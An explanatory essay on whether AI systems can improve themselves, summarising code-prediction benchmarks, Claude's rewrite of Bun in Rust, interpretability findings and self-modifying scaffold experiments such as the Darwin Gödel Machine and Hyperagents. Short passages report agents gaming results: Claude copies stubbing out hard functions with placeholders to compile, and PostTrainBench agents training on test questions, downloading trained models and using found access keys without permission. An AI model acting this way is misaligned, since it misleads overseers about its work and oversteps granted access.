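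Suppose forty lines of a shop's program go through a list of orders, skip the cancelled ones and add up the rest. The box might be labelled "total of valid orders", and the AI could then ignore how the lines do the sum. The hard part is writing a label that keeps what the lines accomplish and drops how someone happened to write them. Ideally, the AI could rewrite the whole program from the labels alone. The post leaves open how to produce such labels.

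### Bookkeeping and concepts

Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* disputes the idea. It opens with a joke about a programmer who wrote thousands of working lines a day until he learned about loops, which can replace many repeated lines with a few.

According to the post, a lot of programming is detailed bookkeeping, which machines do much faster than people, but there is no reason to expect the same advantage in the hard part, which is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program deals with. An AI that could significantly improve its own code would have to outdo a whole field of specialists, each with a career in one technique. An AI of average human ability would know nothing about how AI works, just like the average person.

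People are also already getting better at programming. The author used to punch code into paper cards, and can now do in a few lines what once took a whole box of them. This progress came from new languages and better algorithms, without changes to the brain, and the author had seen no argument that this approach should work less well than rearranging the underlying machinery.

Parts of the post are out of date. It describes automatic programming, in which a computer turns written requirements into a program, as a field that disappeared in the 1980s, but language models now do it routinely. They also have far more knowledge of AI research than the average person. The distinction between bookkeeping and concepts is still useful, because a model could be superb at one and mediocre at the other.

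### Predicting what a program will do

Language models normally read code as tokens, like any other text, and have no separate module for it. Training on huge amounts of code may still have given them something like the sense for code that Yudkowsky described. One way to check is to ask a model what a program will print for a given input, without letting it run any code.

In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict a program's output and intermediate values, using 400 cases from 371 programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. One program goes through a string of 0s and 1s and updates a few running totals at each character. The models had to predict its final output for a string of five characters and for one of 1,002. For the longer string, they also had to give the totals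 after 501 characters and at the end of the loop.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the four models, with missing answers counted as wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" means the lowest reasoning setting.

| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values during the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
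| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Most of the ability disappears when the models can't reason first. People recognise a chair without having to work out what it is, so a model that perceived code in the same way should lose much less. These models seem to work out what code does step by step, as human programmers do. But the test could miss this kind of perception, because a model might recognise a familiar algorithm at once and still get the total after 501 characters wrong. Chen and colleagues also point out that a right answer doesn't show whether the model followed every step, found a formula or recognised the program.

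The same program was harder for the models to predict on a longer run. Across 2,397 pairs of Python results, answers changed from right to wrong on the longer input in 528 cases and from wrong to right in 147. The longer inputs could also send the program down different branches, so length may not be the only cause. The worst results came from a routine in NetworkX, a real library for analysing networks. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions right, and no other model got any. One routine isn't enough to represent all library code, but this result suggests that tests using contest programs may overstate the models' ability.

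An agent can run the program instead of predicting its behavior, and usually it should. Prediction matters more when a run would be slow or risky, for example when an agent wants to know whether an edit to its own scaffold will stop it from working.

Before changing a function, an agent also needs to know which other parts of the program use it. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can tell which functions call which in real Python, JavaScript and Java programs. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.9 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and invented calls. Models listed calls in branches that the program never took and misidentified which version of a function it would run. Newer models may do better, but an agent that relied on such a list to edit its scaffold would sometimes break it.

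### Training a model on what code does

In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team tried to teach a model what code does as well as what it looks like. The team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of their variables before and after each line. It then trained Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights, to predict these records from the source code. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion of simulating each line on many inputs, except that the model itself learns to simulate the code.

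On a standard test of short functions, the model predicted about 97 per cent of the intermediate states exactly and 88 per cent of the final outputs. When it reasoned in ordinary words instead, it got 94 per cent of the outputs right but used more than twice as many tokens. When asked whether programs would ever finish running, it scored 37 per cent if it answered directly and 94 per cent if it could reason first. Answering that every program finishes would have scored 50 per cent.

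The most useful result for this argument comes from smaller models the team trained on different mixtures of data. Adding the execution records raised the share of outputs a model predicted correctly from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent, but the share of real software faults it fixed barely changed, going from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent. Adding records of agents working on software raised that share to 22.1 per cent.

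The model got much better at the bookkeeping but no better at repairs, as one would expect from the Foresight post. But these models were small and fixed fewer than a quarter of the faults, so they may have lacked other skills needed to use the new one.

According to *Debugging code world models* (2026), code world models fail mainly in two ways. Some runs are so long that the record exceeds the model's token limit. The models also make mistakes with text values, even in very short programs. This may be partly because a model can receive a word as two or three tokens, which can make its letters hard to track.

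### Half a million lines in 11 days

The prediction tests take away the tools that agents normally use. With tools, agents can work on far more code than any of these tests contain. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The work took 11 days:

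1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long the program needs each piece of data in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers didn't see the first copy's reasoning, so it couldn't persuade them that the code was fine.
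3. The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, and 64 copies divided these up and fixed them.
4. The copies ran Bun's own tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on all six platforms. On Linux alone, the tests make about 1.4 million checks.

The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies ran commands that interfered with each other's work. Later, some of them got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with placeholders.

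Sumner is describing his employer's product, but some of his account is easy to check. Willison (2026) searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

The project was bookkeeping, as the Foresight author uses the word, because a translation keeps the concepts that the original programmers invented. It also depended on unusually thorough tests, which happened to be written in a third language and so ran unchanged on the new version. Even so, few people would have called translating half a million lines easy.

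The rewrite from Zig to Rust introduced 19 known faults, which is very few for a program of this size, and all have since been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list inside a check that the addition had worked. Rust leaves checks of that type out of the finished program, so the new version never added the file. An AI system that could sense what code does separately from how it looks should catch this mistake, but the copies that reviewed the code missed it.

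Claude made Claude Code, software that it runs on, start about 10 per cent faster on Linux, but this did not improve how well the model programs.

### Opening the weights

People chose the names, comments and structure in Bun's source code so that others could follow it. In source code, a reader might find a line that rejects a payment if the account is empty. A model's weights have no such names, comments or structure. Code World Model, which anyone can download under a research licence, is a file of 32 billion numbers, and a line from it, printed as text, might read 0.0173.

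Even at one token per number, these weights would fill GPT-6 Astra's context window 32,000 times. A bigger problem than their length is that they are hard to interpret. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce errors in the output, and nothing in the process gives each weight a single function. One weight may affect grammar, arithmetic and facts about France, and each of these also depends on a vast number of other weights. An engineer can know exactly how the numbers combine to produce a token and still be unable to explain why the model produced that token.

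In 2002 Yudkowsky expected AI to have a large advantage over people in observing and changing itself, because its design could let it do so at many more levels. But he also warned, more accurately for present-day models, that a real AI might not inherit the advantages of ordinary computer programs, because it would differ from them as much as a person differs from a cell.

Many agents can't read their own weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and an agent that uses one of these models normally has no tool for accessing them.

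The agent may be able to read its scaffold, but the scaffold supplies a fairly small part of its ability. *CWM* reports results for Code World Model with several scaffolds on the same set of software faults. The model fixed 53.9 per cent with the paper's own scaffold and 37.6 per cent with Mini-SWE-Agent, whose core is only about 100 lines of Python, so even a very simple scaffold kept about 70 per cent of the score. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that the scaffold sometimes matters more.

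### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network computed the approximate sum, another computed the last digit, 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. The researchers got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take them hours to analyze.

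AI systems can do some of this work. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Over 1,000 of the explanations, about one in 300, scored highly.

In 2025 Anthropic asked an AI agent to find a flaw that researchers had trained into a model. The agent could question the model and examine its internal features. It found the underlying cause in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. Today's agents are much stronger and would probably do better. But it's easier to find a particular flaw in a model than to work out which weights to change to make the model more intelligent.

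A model might also know something about itself without any of these tools, but Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently didn't know how it did addition. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, which wasn't the method they had traced.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this kind of self-knowledge more directly in October 2025. He recorded the pattern that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in a model's hidden states. He then added it to the hidden states in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported one when he hadn't added a pattern, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

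These reports were about the model's hidden states, which change with every token, rather than its weights. The model was roughly like a person who sometimes knows what she is thinking about but can't observe her own neurons.

### Changing weights without understanding them

A defender of premise 2 can reply that an AI doesn't need to understand its weights to improve them, because people don't either. Training works backwards from a model's errors to adjust its weights, and nobody has to know what any of the weights do. It raised the scores of some open models on the test of function calls by up to 55.6 points. One of them, with 32 billion weights, came within 1.7 points of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*. An agent can also write and start a training program, and some already do.

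This is a good answer to the objection that weights are unreadable, but it doesn't give AI any special access. Human developers can open the same file and run the same training program, and they understand the numbers about as poorly as an AI does. Any advantage an AI has here probably comes from its speed and many copies.

Training without understanding also takes a lot of compute, because the only way to learn what a change does is to make it and test the result. Meta's team had to train each version of its small model on another trillion tokens to find out that execution records didn't help with repairs.

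## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite their tools or themselves

Trial and error is much faster with a scaffold than with weights. An agent can change a few lines of its own Python code in a minute and soon test whether the new version works better. Most self-improvement experiments therefore leave the model's weights alone and follow the same procedure. An agent edits its scaffold, an ordinary program tests the new version on a set of tasks and keeps it if it is good enough, and the cycle repeats from one of the versions kept so far.

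Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter procedure in 2003, in *Goedel Machines*. His hypothetical program could rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a formal proof that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove this about an agent built on a language model, since a model may use even a sensible new tool badly if it wasn't trained with it. Later systems kept the name but tested changes instead of requiring a proof.

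In 2023, Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer, a short program that prompts a model for better versions of a piece of code and picks the best one. They then had it improve its own code. With GPT-4, the program got better at improving other code, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse. The procedure was the same both times, so the outcome depended on whether the model's suggestions were good enough.

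### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a deliberately basic agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other could show a whole file or overwrite a whole file, but nothing smaller. The agent solved 20.0 per cent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python projects. The experiment then went through 80 rounds, each of which worked like this:

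1. An ordinary program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

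The choice of parent is partly random. Each agent gets a weight of *s* × *h*, where

*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) and *h* = 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solved, and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solved half its tasks and has nine offspring gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solved a fifth and has no offspring gets 0.047 × 1 = 0.047, so the program is almost as likely to pick it. This way, poor agents can still become useful ancestors.

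The best agent solved 50.0 per cent. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. In a cheaper run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Several of the changes were improvements to tools. The agent rewrote its file tool to show a chosen range of lines, then replaced the command that overwrote whole files. The new command swaps one passage for another and makes no change if the original passage appears more than once. The agent also added a check that made it start again, up to three attempts in all, if its changes to a project were empty or touched only the tests.

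Claude, the model that wrote the change, may have remembered the editing command more than invented it. The command's name, "str_replace", and the names of its settings match those of an editing tool that Anthropic had already released for Claude. Recalling a good tool still helps the agent, but it gives less reason to expect a long series of new tools.

Later versions also gained by attempting a task several times and having a model choose the best answer. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the gain came from this and how much from better tools. They note that higher-scoring agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

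The result was about as good as that of OpenHands, the best open scaffold written by people. OpenHands used the same model and scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks, a difference of two tasks. Some closed commercial systems scored higher than both. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the score would have kept improving in a longer run.

### Carrying over to other models

The best agent from the SWE-bench run also beat the starting agent with models it hadn't used before. It scored 33.0 per cent against 23.0 with o3-mini, and 59.5 against 19.0 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Polyglot it scored 28.9 per cent, about twice the starting agent's score, though the run had never used Polyglot exercises.

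Claude 3.7 Sonnet was newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did no better with the starting scaffold. The scaffold was evidently limiting it, so much of the rise to 59.5 per cent probably came from removing limits the researchers had built in. They had good reason to start with a simple scaffold, since it makes improvement easy to see, but a gain from such a low start is weak evidence of how much a good scaffold could improve.

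The improvements from the Polyglot run, in which the agent used o3-mini, transferred much less well to other models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 33.3 per cent on Polyglot, against 32.0 for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8 against 35.6. Differences of about one point could easily be chance, though Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise. Many of the changes may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

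### What happens when the improver stays the same

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of the exercises.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

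The version in which the starting agent makes every change is close to the test needed for premise 3, which is to give an improver back its old tools and see whether its improvements get worse. The agents doing the tasks could still get better, but the agent editing them always had the original crude file tool. This version reached 39.0 per cent on SWE-bench. A fixed improver therefore produced 19 of the 30 points of improvement, and the other 11 came only when the improvers could improve too.

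A likely reason is that better tools caused fewer botched edits. Over 80 rounds, the full system produced about 41 agents that could still edit code (51.3 per cent of the new agents), compared with about 26 (32.5 per cent) when the starting agent made every change. An agent that can replace a single passage has far fewer chances to break something than one that has to write out a whole file to change one line.

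This is evidence that a better tool can make a better improver, but the comparison on SWE-bench seems to rest on a single run of each version, and the full system cost about twice as much as the version with a fixed improver. In both versions, o1 proposed the changes, so the experiment couldn't show whether later agents, which were apparently better at carrying out ideas, would also have been better at proposing them.

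The version that always modifies the best agent works much like Robeyns and colleagues' Self-Improving Coding Agent, which they reported improved from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. In this comparison, however, that approach performed much worse than the full system. The best agent in the full run had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a system that always modified the best agent so far would have abandoned both.

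### Scoring better and improving better

If a weak agent can have strong descendants, its score may be a poor guide to its value as an improver. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied this directly. They borrowed the word "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the run:

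CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)], taken over every agent *a*′ in the clade of *a*

Here *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over the ways the run might go. Nobody can know this value in advance, so the system estimates it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far. Suppose agent A passes 6 tests out of 10 and its two offspring pass 5 and 4. Agent B passes only 4, but its offspring pass 6 and 8:

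A: (6 + 5 + 4) / 30 = 50%

B: (4 + 6 + 8) / 30 = 60%

The Huxley-Gödel Machine can favour building on one agent even when another has a higher score of its own. It also selects agents partly at random, so that those with few test results aren't ruled out too early.

Wang and colleagues then checked how well each way of choosing parents matched the scores an agent's best descendant reached. They ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and their own system, and calculated correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

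| How the system judges an agent | SWE-bench sample | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Its own score (Self-Improving Coding Agent) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Pooled score of its clade (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to agents with more test results. An agent's own score accounted for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in how well its best descendant did. Without the weighting, the pooled score's advantage shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44 on the SWE-bench sample but grows on Polyglot.

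Some of the mismatch may come from how Wang and colleagues measured success. Early agents usually score low, but they have the most descendants and so the most chances for a descendant to do very well. Every other agent in the run descends from the starting agent, so it would rank at or near the top for its best descendant even if it were poor at making improvements. A fairer comparison would give each agent the same number of offspring and see whose were best.

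The pooled score saved a lot of computing. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three systems started at 40.0 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent in 517 hours of processor time, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent, only two tasks fewer, in 1,231 hours. The Self-Improving Coding Agent reached 50.0 per cent before its requests became too long for the model's context window and it got stuck.

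In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from a better scaffold and raised its score with GPT-5-mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On unseen tasks from a related set, the machine's best agent scored 40.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 for the starting agent and 39.6 for the human-designed SWE-agent. With GPT-5, a stronger model, the machine's best agent scored 47.8 per cent on the unseen tasks, compared with 48.3 for the best officially checked entry, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Automatic search again roughly matched good human design, but the gain was 8 points instead of 30 because the starting scaffold was already decent.

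### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine was built on the assumption that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, since editing a scaffold is programming. This wouldn't hold for an agent that wrote poems, because getting better at poetry would not help it edit its code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore built agents with two parts in one program. One part does the task, and the other, the improver, edits the program, including the improver's own code. The improver's first instruction was little more than "Modify any part of the codebase".

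They tested it on predicting whether AI conferences would accept a paper, and on writing the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. On the papers, the median score over five runs rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a human-written reviewer program. The starting agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5. On the robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of the standard scoring rule.

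These gains came largely from better instructions and procedures. The agents replaced vague advice about being a rigorous reviewer with checklists and explicit rules for when to reject a paper. For the robot, they built up notes on which variables the simulator accepts, and these notes stopped their code from failing.

The improvers also made tools to help with their own work. One wrote a program that recorded the score of every version and calculated whether recent versions were doing better than earlier ones. Another tool, which the agent had added to its own scaffold, kept written notes between rounds, as an engineer's notebook does. In one note, the agent wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should be to combine them. It later noted that version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and attributed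 this to an earlier correction that had gone too far.

To test whether such changes made the improvers better in general, Zhang and colleagues gave them the unfamiliar job of producing an agent to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver could make up to 50 new versions of the grading agent but could no longer change itself. The measure, improvement@50, is the best version's score minus the starting agent's score.

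| Parts carried over from earlier runs | Improvement@50 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 |
| The part that does tasks | 0.100 |
| The improver | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The improver had learned on tasks involving papers and robots, but it also helped with mathematics. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks gained nothing in mathematics. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system can learn to make better improvements, and that this skill is different from scoring well on a task.

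The starting score was again zero because of a formatting problem, which the untrained improver usually failed to fix in 50 tries. Part of the gain of 0.630 therefore comes from fixing that one problem. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds and let the improvers keep changing themselves, those without earlier experience nearly caught up, reaching 0.610 compared with 0.640 for those with it, a difference that could be chance.

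Both groups may have been close to the limit of what the model could do on this task. Starting from a human-written grader, an experienced improver raised the score from 0.670 to 0.700, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full set of problems. These gains are useful but small. The model's weights, the tests and the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

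### Scaffolds made for another model or a single task

*Meta-Harness* (2026), by Lee and colleagues, uses one agent to design the scaffold for another model. According to *HERO* (2026), which ran the method on programming tasks, the designer reads the code, records and scores of earlier scaffolds and writes new ones. It can change the prompts, memory, number of calls to the model and how the scaffold checks answers. In the *HERO* runs, GPT-5 wrote three candidates per round and used up its budget in 4 to 11 rounds.

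*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) reports that, on a text-classification task, Meta-Harness found a scaffold that was more accurate on average than several other methods. The scaffold also put fewer tokens in the context window, so the gain didn't come from giving the model more text. But the AI designer's own scaffold stays the same, however good the scaffolds it writes become. *AutoDesign* (2026) takes a similar approach to visual design work and also keeps the model's weights fixed.

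*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* trains a model with 8 billion weights both to solve tasks and to edit its own scaffold, without an outside designer, so the weights and the scaffold change together. On the same text-classification task, this small model did about as well as Meta-Harness, which used a much stronger model to design its scaffold.

Live-SWE-agent (2025) changes its scaffold, mainly its tools, while it works on a software problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). For example, an agent that repeatedly has to find the same kind of function might write a small search program and use it for the rest of the job. This avoids testing dozens of versions, and the tool can suit the problem exactly.

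### Changing the weights

A fixed model limits all the scaffold experiments. SEAL (Zweiger et al., 2025) changes the model's weights instead. The model reads a passage and writes training material from it, such as a list of facts that follow from the passage. The system trains the model on that material, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing the passage again. If the answers improve, the system also trains the model to write more material of that kind.

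On one reading test, a model trained on the passages alone answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly. Adding material that the model wrote before any practice raised this to 39.7 per cent. Material that it wrote after practice raised it to 47.0 per cent instead, slightly more than material from the much larger GPT-4.1 did. But as the model learned new passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones. New training can damage almost any existing ability, whereas an agent can add a search tool to its scaffold without losing its file editor.

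Agents can also train other models. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small model that has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent has 10 hours on one powerful chip to make the model as good as possible at a particular test. Models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions trained by the models' own developers.

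Newer agents come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.5 per cent before training. GPT-5.5 raised this to 27.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to 36.5, while Alibaba's official version scores 44.8. GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and the official version.

| Test | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
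|---|---|---|
| Calling functions | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Programming | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Science questions | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Open-ended requests | 13.6 | 49.2 |

The agent beat Alibaba's team at calling functions, where right answers have a strict format that is easy to check. It did worst on open-ended requests. The averages understate the human team's lead, because the agent trained for one test at a time, while the official model has to handle all kinds of tasks. But Alibaba's team surely had far more than the agent's 10 hours and one chip.

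*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading models that someone else had already trained, or using access keys they found to generate training data without permission. Any system that keeps whatever scores best has this problem, and it gets worse if later versions build on one that got its score by cheating.

Better scaffolds can also make agents better at training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that raised scores on PostTrainBench. One organises the search for training data as a tree of attempts and keeps a shared record of what worked, and another has the agent plan, train and test in separate steps. RSI-Dojo produces tasks for practising model training, so that the skill can become part of a model's weights instead of its scaffold.

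### Self-modification or good tool-making

If the scaffold counts as part of the system that does an agent's thinking, the practical test of self-modification is whether the changed part makes the next change.

| System | What changes | Does the changed part make the next change? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | Its own improvement program | Yes |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent, Darwin Gödel Machine, Huxley-Gödel Machine | Their own scaffolds | Yes |
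| Hyperagents | Their own scaffolds, including the improver | Yes |
| SEAL | Its own weights | Yes |
| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools, during one task | Only within that task |
| Meta-Harness, AutoDesign | Another model's scaffold | No |
| Agents in PostTrainBench | Another model's weights | No |

Meta-Harness and the agents in PostTrainBench work like engineers building something for someone else, however well they do it. Live-SWE-agent is a borderline case because it changes the scaffold it is using, but unless the tools are kept after the task, it is closer to a carpenter making a jig for one job.

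A system can also pass this test without becoming a better improver. The untrained improver in the *Hyperagents* experiments could produce up to 50 new agents but usually achieved no improvement. Only the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, SEAL and the Self-Taught Optimizer with GPT-4 have comparisons showing that later improvers did better than earlier ones, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine the later improvers may only have broken less code.

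The agents that edited their scaffolds most freely couldn't change their underlying models. SEAL changed its weights, but it couldn't edit the training program, which people had written. An agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its own model, run it, and use the new model to make the next change. Zhang and colleagues had this in mind for the Darwin Gödel Machine but left it for later because training a model takes so much computing.

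## Whether a better tool speeds up the next improvement

An agent that builds a better search tool can use it while working on its next improvement. How much that helps depends on how much of the work is searching. Suppose one round of improvement takes the agent 100 minutes, including 10 minutes of searching its own code. If the new tool makes searching ten times faster, the round takes 91 minutes, which makes the agent only about 10 per cent faster overall.

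### Speeding up part of a job

Computer engineers call the rule behind this example Amdahl's law. If a tool makes a share *p* of a job *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the job the tool affects (*p*) | Speed-up if the tool is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the tool takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
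| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |

If searching takes a tenth of the agent's time, a better search tool can make the agent at most about 11 per cent faster. Tools that took over other parts of the job, such as running tests or working out why they failed, would help far more.

Close coupling can raise both numbers. Judging by the logs that Xia and colleagues collected, a faster keyboard affects only about a twentieth of a programmer's working time. An agent that can open, edit and run files itself can use tools for most steps in repairing a program, so *p* may be much higher.

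But compounding depends on *p* for the work of finding the next improvement, which may be lower than *p* for ordinary tasks. In *Engelbart*, Yudkowsky (2008) supposes that Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be about 2 per cent.

The formula gives nearly the same answer. Removing a sixth of the work makes a job 20 per cent faster. If the typewriter accounts for only a sixtieth of the work, removing it makes the job 1.7 per cent faster. Yudkowsky assumed the factor of ten, and nobody had measured it.

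Hanson found such low figures hard to believe. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computer tools made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than they would be with 1950s tools, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50 per cent gain would not impress him unless it led to tools that produced further gains.

### Gains that lead to further gains

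Yudkowsky gives the example of a 50 per cent boost to productivity that leads to another boost of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. Together they come to

1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

The second and third boosts add little to the first. To see when a series like this keeps going, it helps to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose the first boost multiplies productivity by *b*, and each later boost, measured as a logarithm, is *k* times the one before. The total is then

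ln(total) = ln *b* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = ln *b* / (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. With *b* = 1.5 and *k* = 0.2, the boosts are 50 per cent, 8.4 per cent, 1.6 per cent and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.66. If *k* is 1, every round adds another 50 per cent. If *k* is above 1, the boosts themselves keep getting bigger.

The total can be large even when *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.9, the same first boost eventually multiplies productivity by 58. To argue that the total is small, someone would have to show that self-improvement runs out early, not just that it must run out.

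In practice *k* would probably fall over time, because people and programs tend to find the easy improvements first. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes an extreme version of this argument without endorsing it. In many search problems, each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the last, so an effort of *w* yields a gain of ln *w*. An effort of a million units then yields about 13.8 units of improvement. If the AI reinvests those, it has 1,000,013.8 units of effort, which still yield about 13.8.

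Coupling helps most with the time each round takes, which is separate from the size of the boost. Suppose the boosts of 50, 10 and 1 per cent take a team three years. Tools that make the team's work 3.6 times faster would bring the same boosts in ten months. That might matter enormously to a competitor, but productivity would still level off at 1.67 times its starting level. Coupling can therefore raise *p* and *s* a great deal and leave *k* well below 1.

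More speed can also allow a wider search, which might raise *k*. But the gain may be small, as the example of a compiler that works on its own code shows.

### The compiler and Eurisko

An ordinary compiler that optimises itself gains speed only once, because the faster version makes exactly the same optimisations. Further passes don't make it faster, even though few programs have more complete access to their own code.

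Yudkowsky considered a cleverer compiler that searches for optimisations until it runs out of time. A faster version can search further and find some that the original missed. If the first round makes the compiler 20 per cent faster, that version searches 20 per cent more and produces one that is 24 per cent faster than the original. The next is 24.8 per cent faster. Each extra gain is a fifth of the last, so the total levels off at 25 per cent. Yudkowsky called even this unrealistic, because it assumes that twice as much searching finds twice as much to improve.

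Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko could change how it solved problems as well as make itself faster. Lenat gave it rules of thumb for solving problems and other rules for inventing and changing rules. It began with advice to investigate extreme cases and later turned to cases close to the extremes. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a person before. But its changes led to fewer and fewer useful changes, even though Lenat weeded out bad rules himself.

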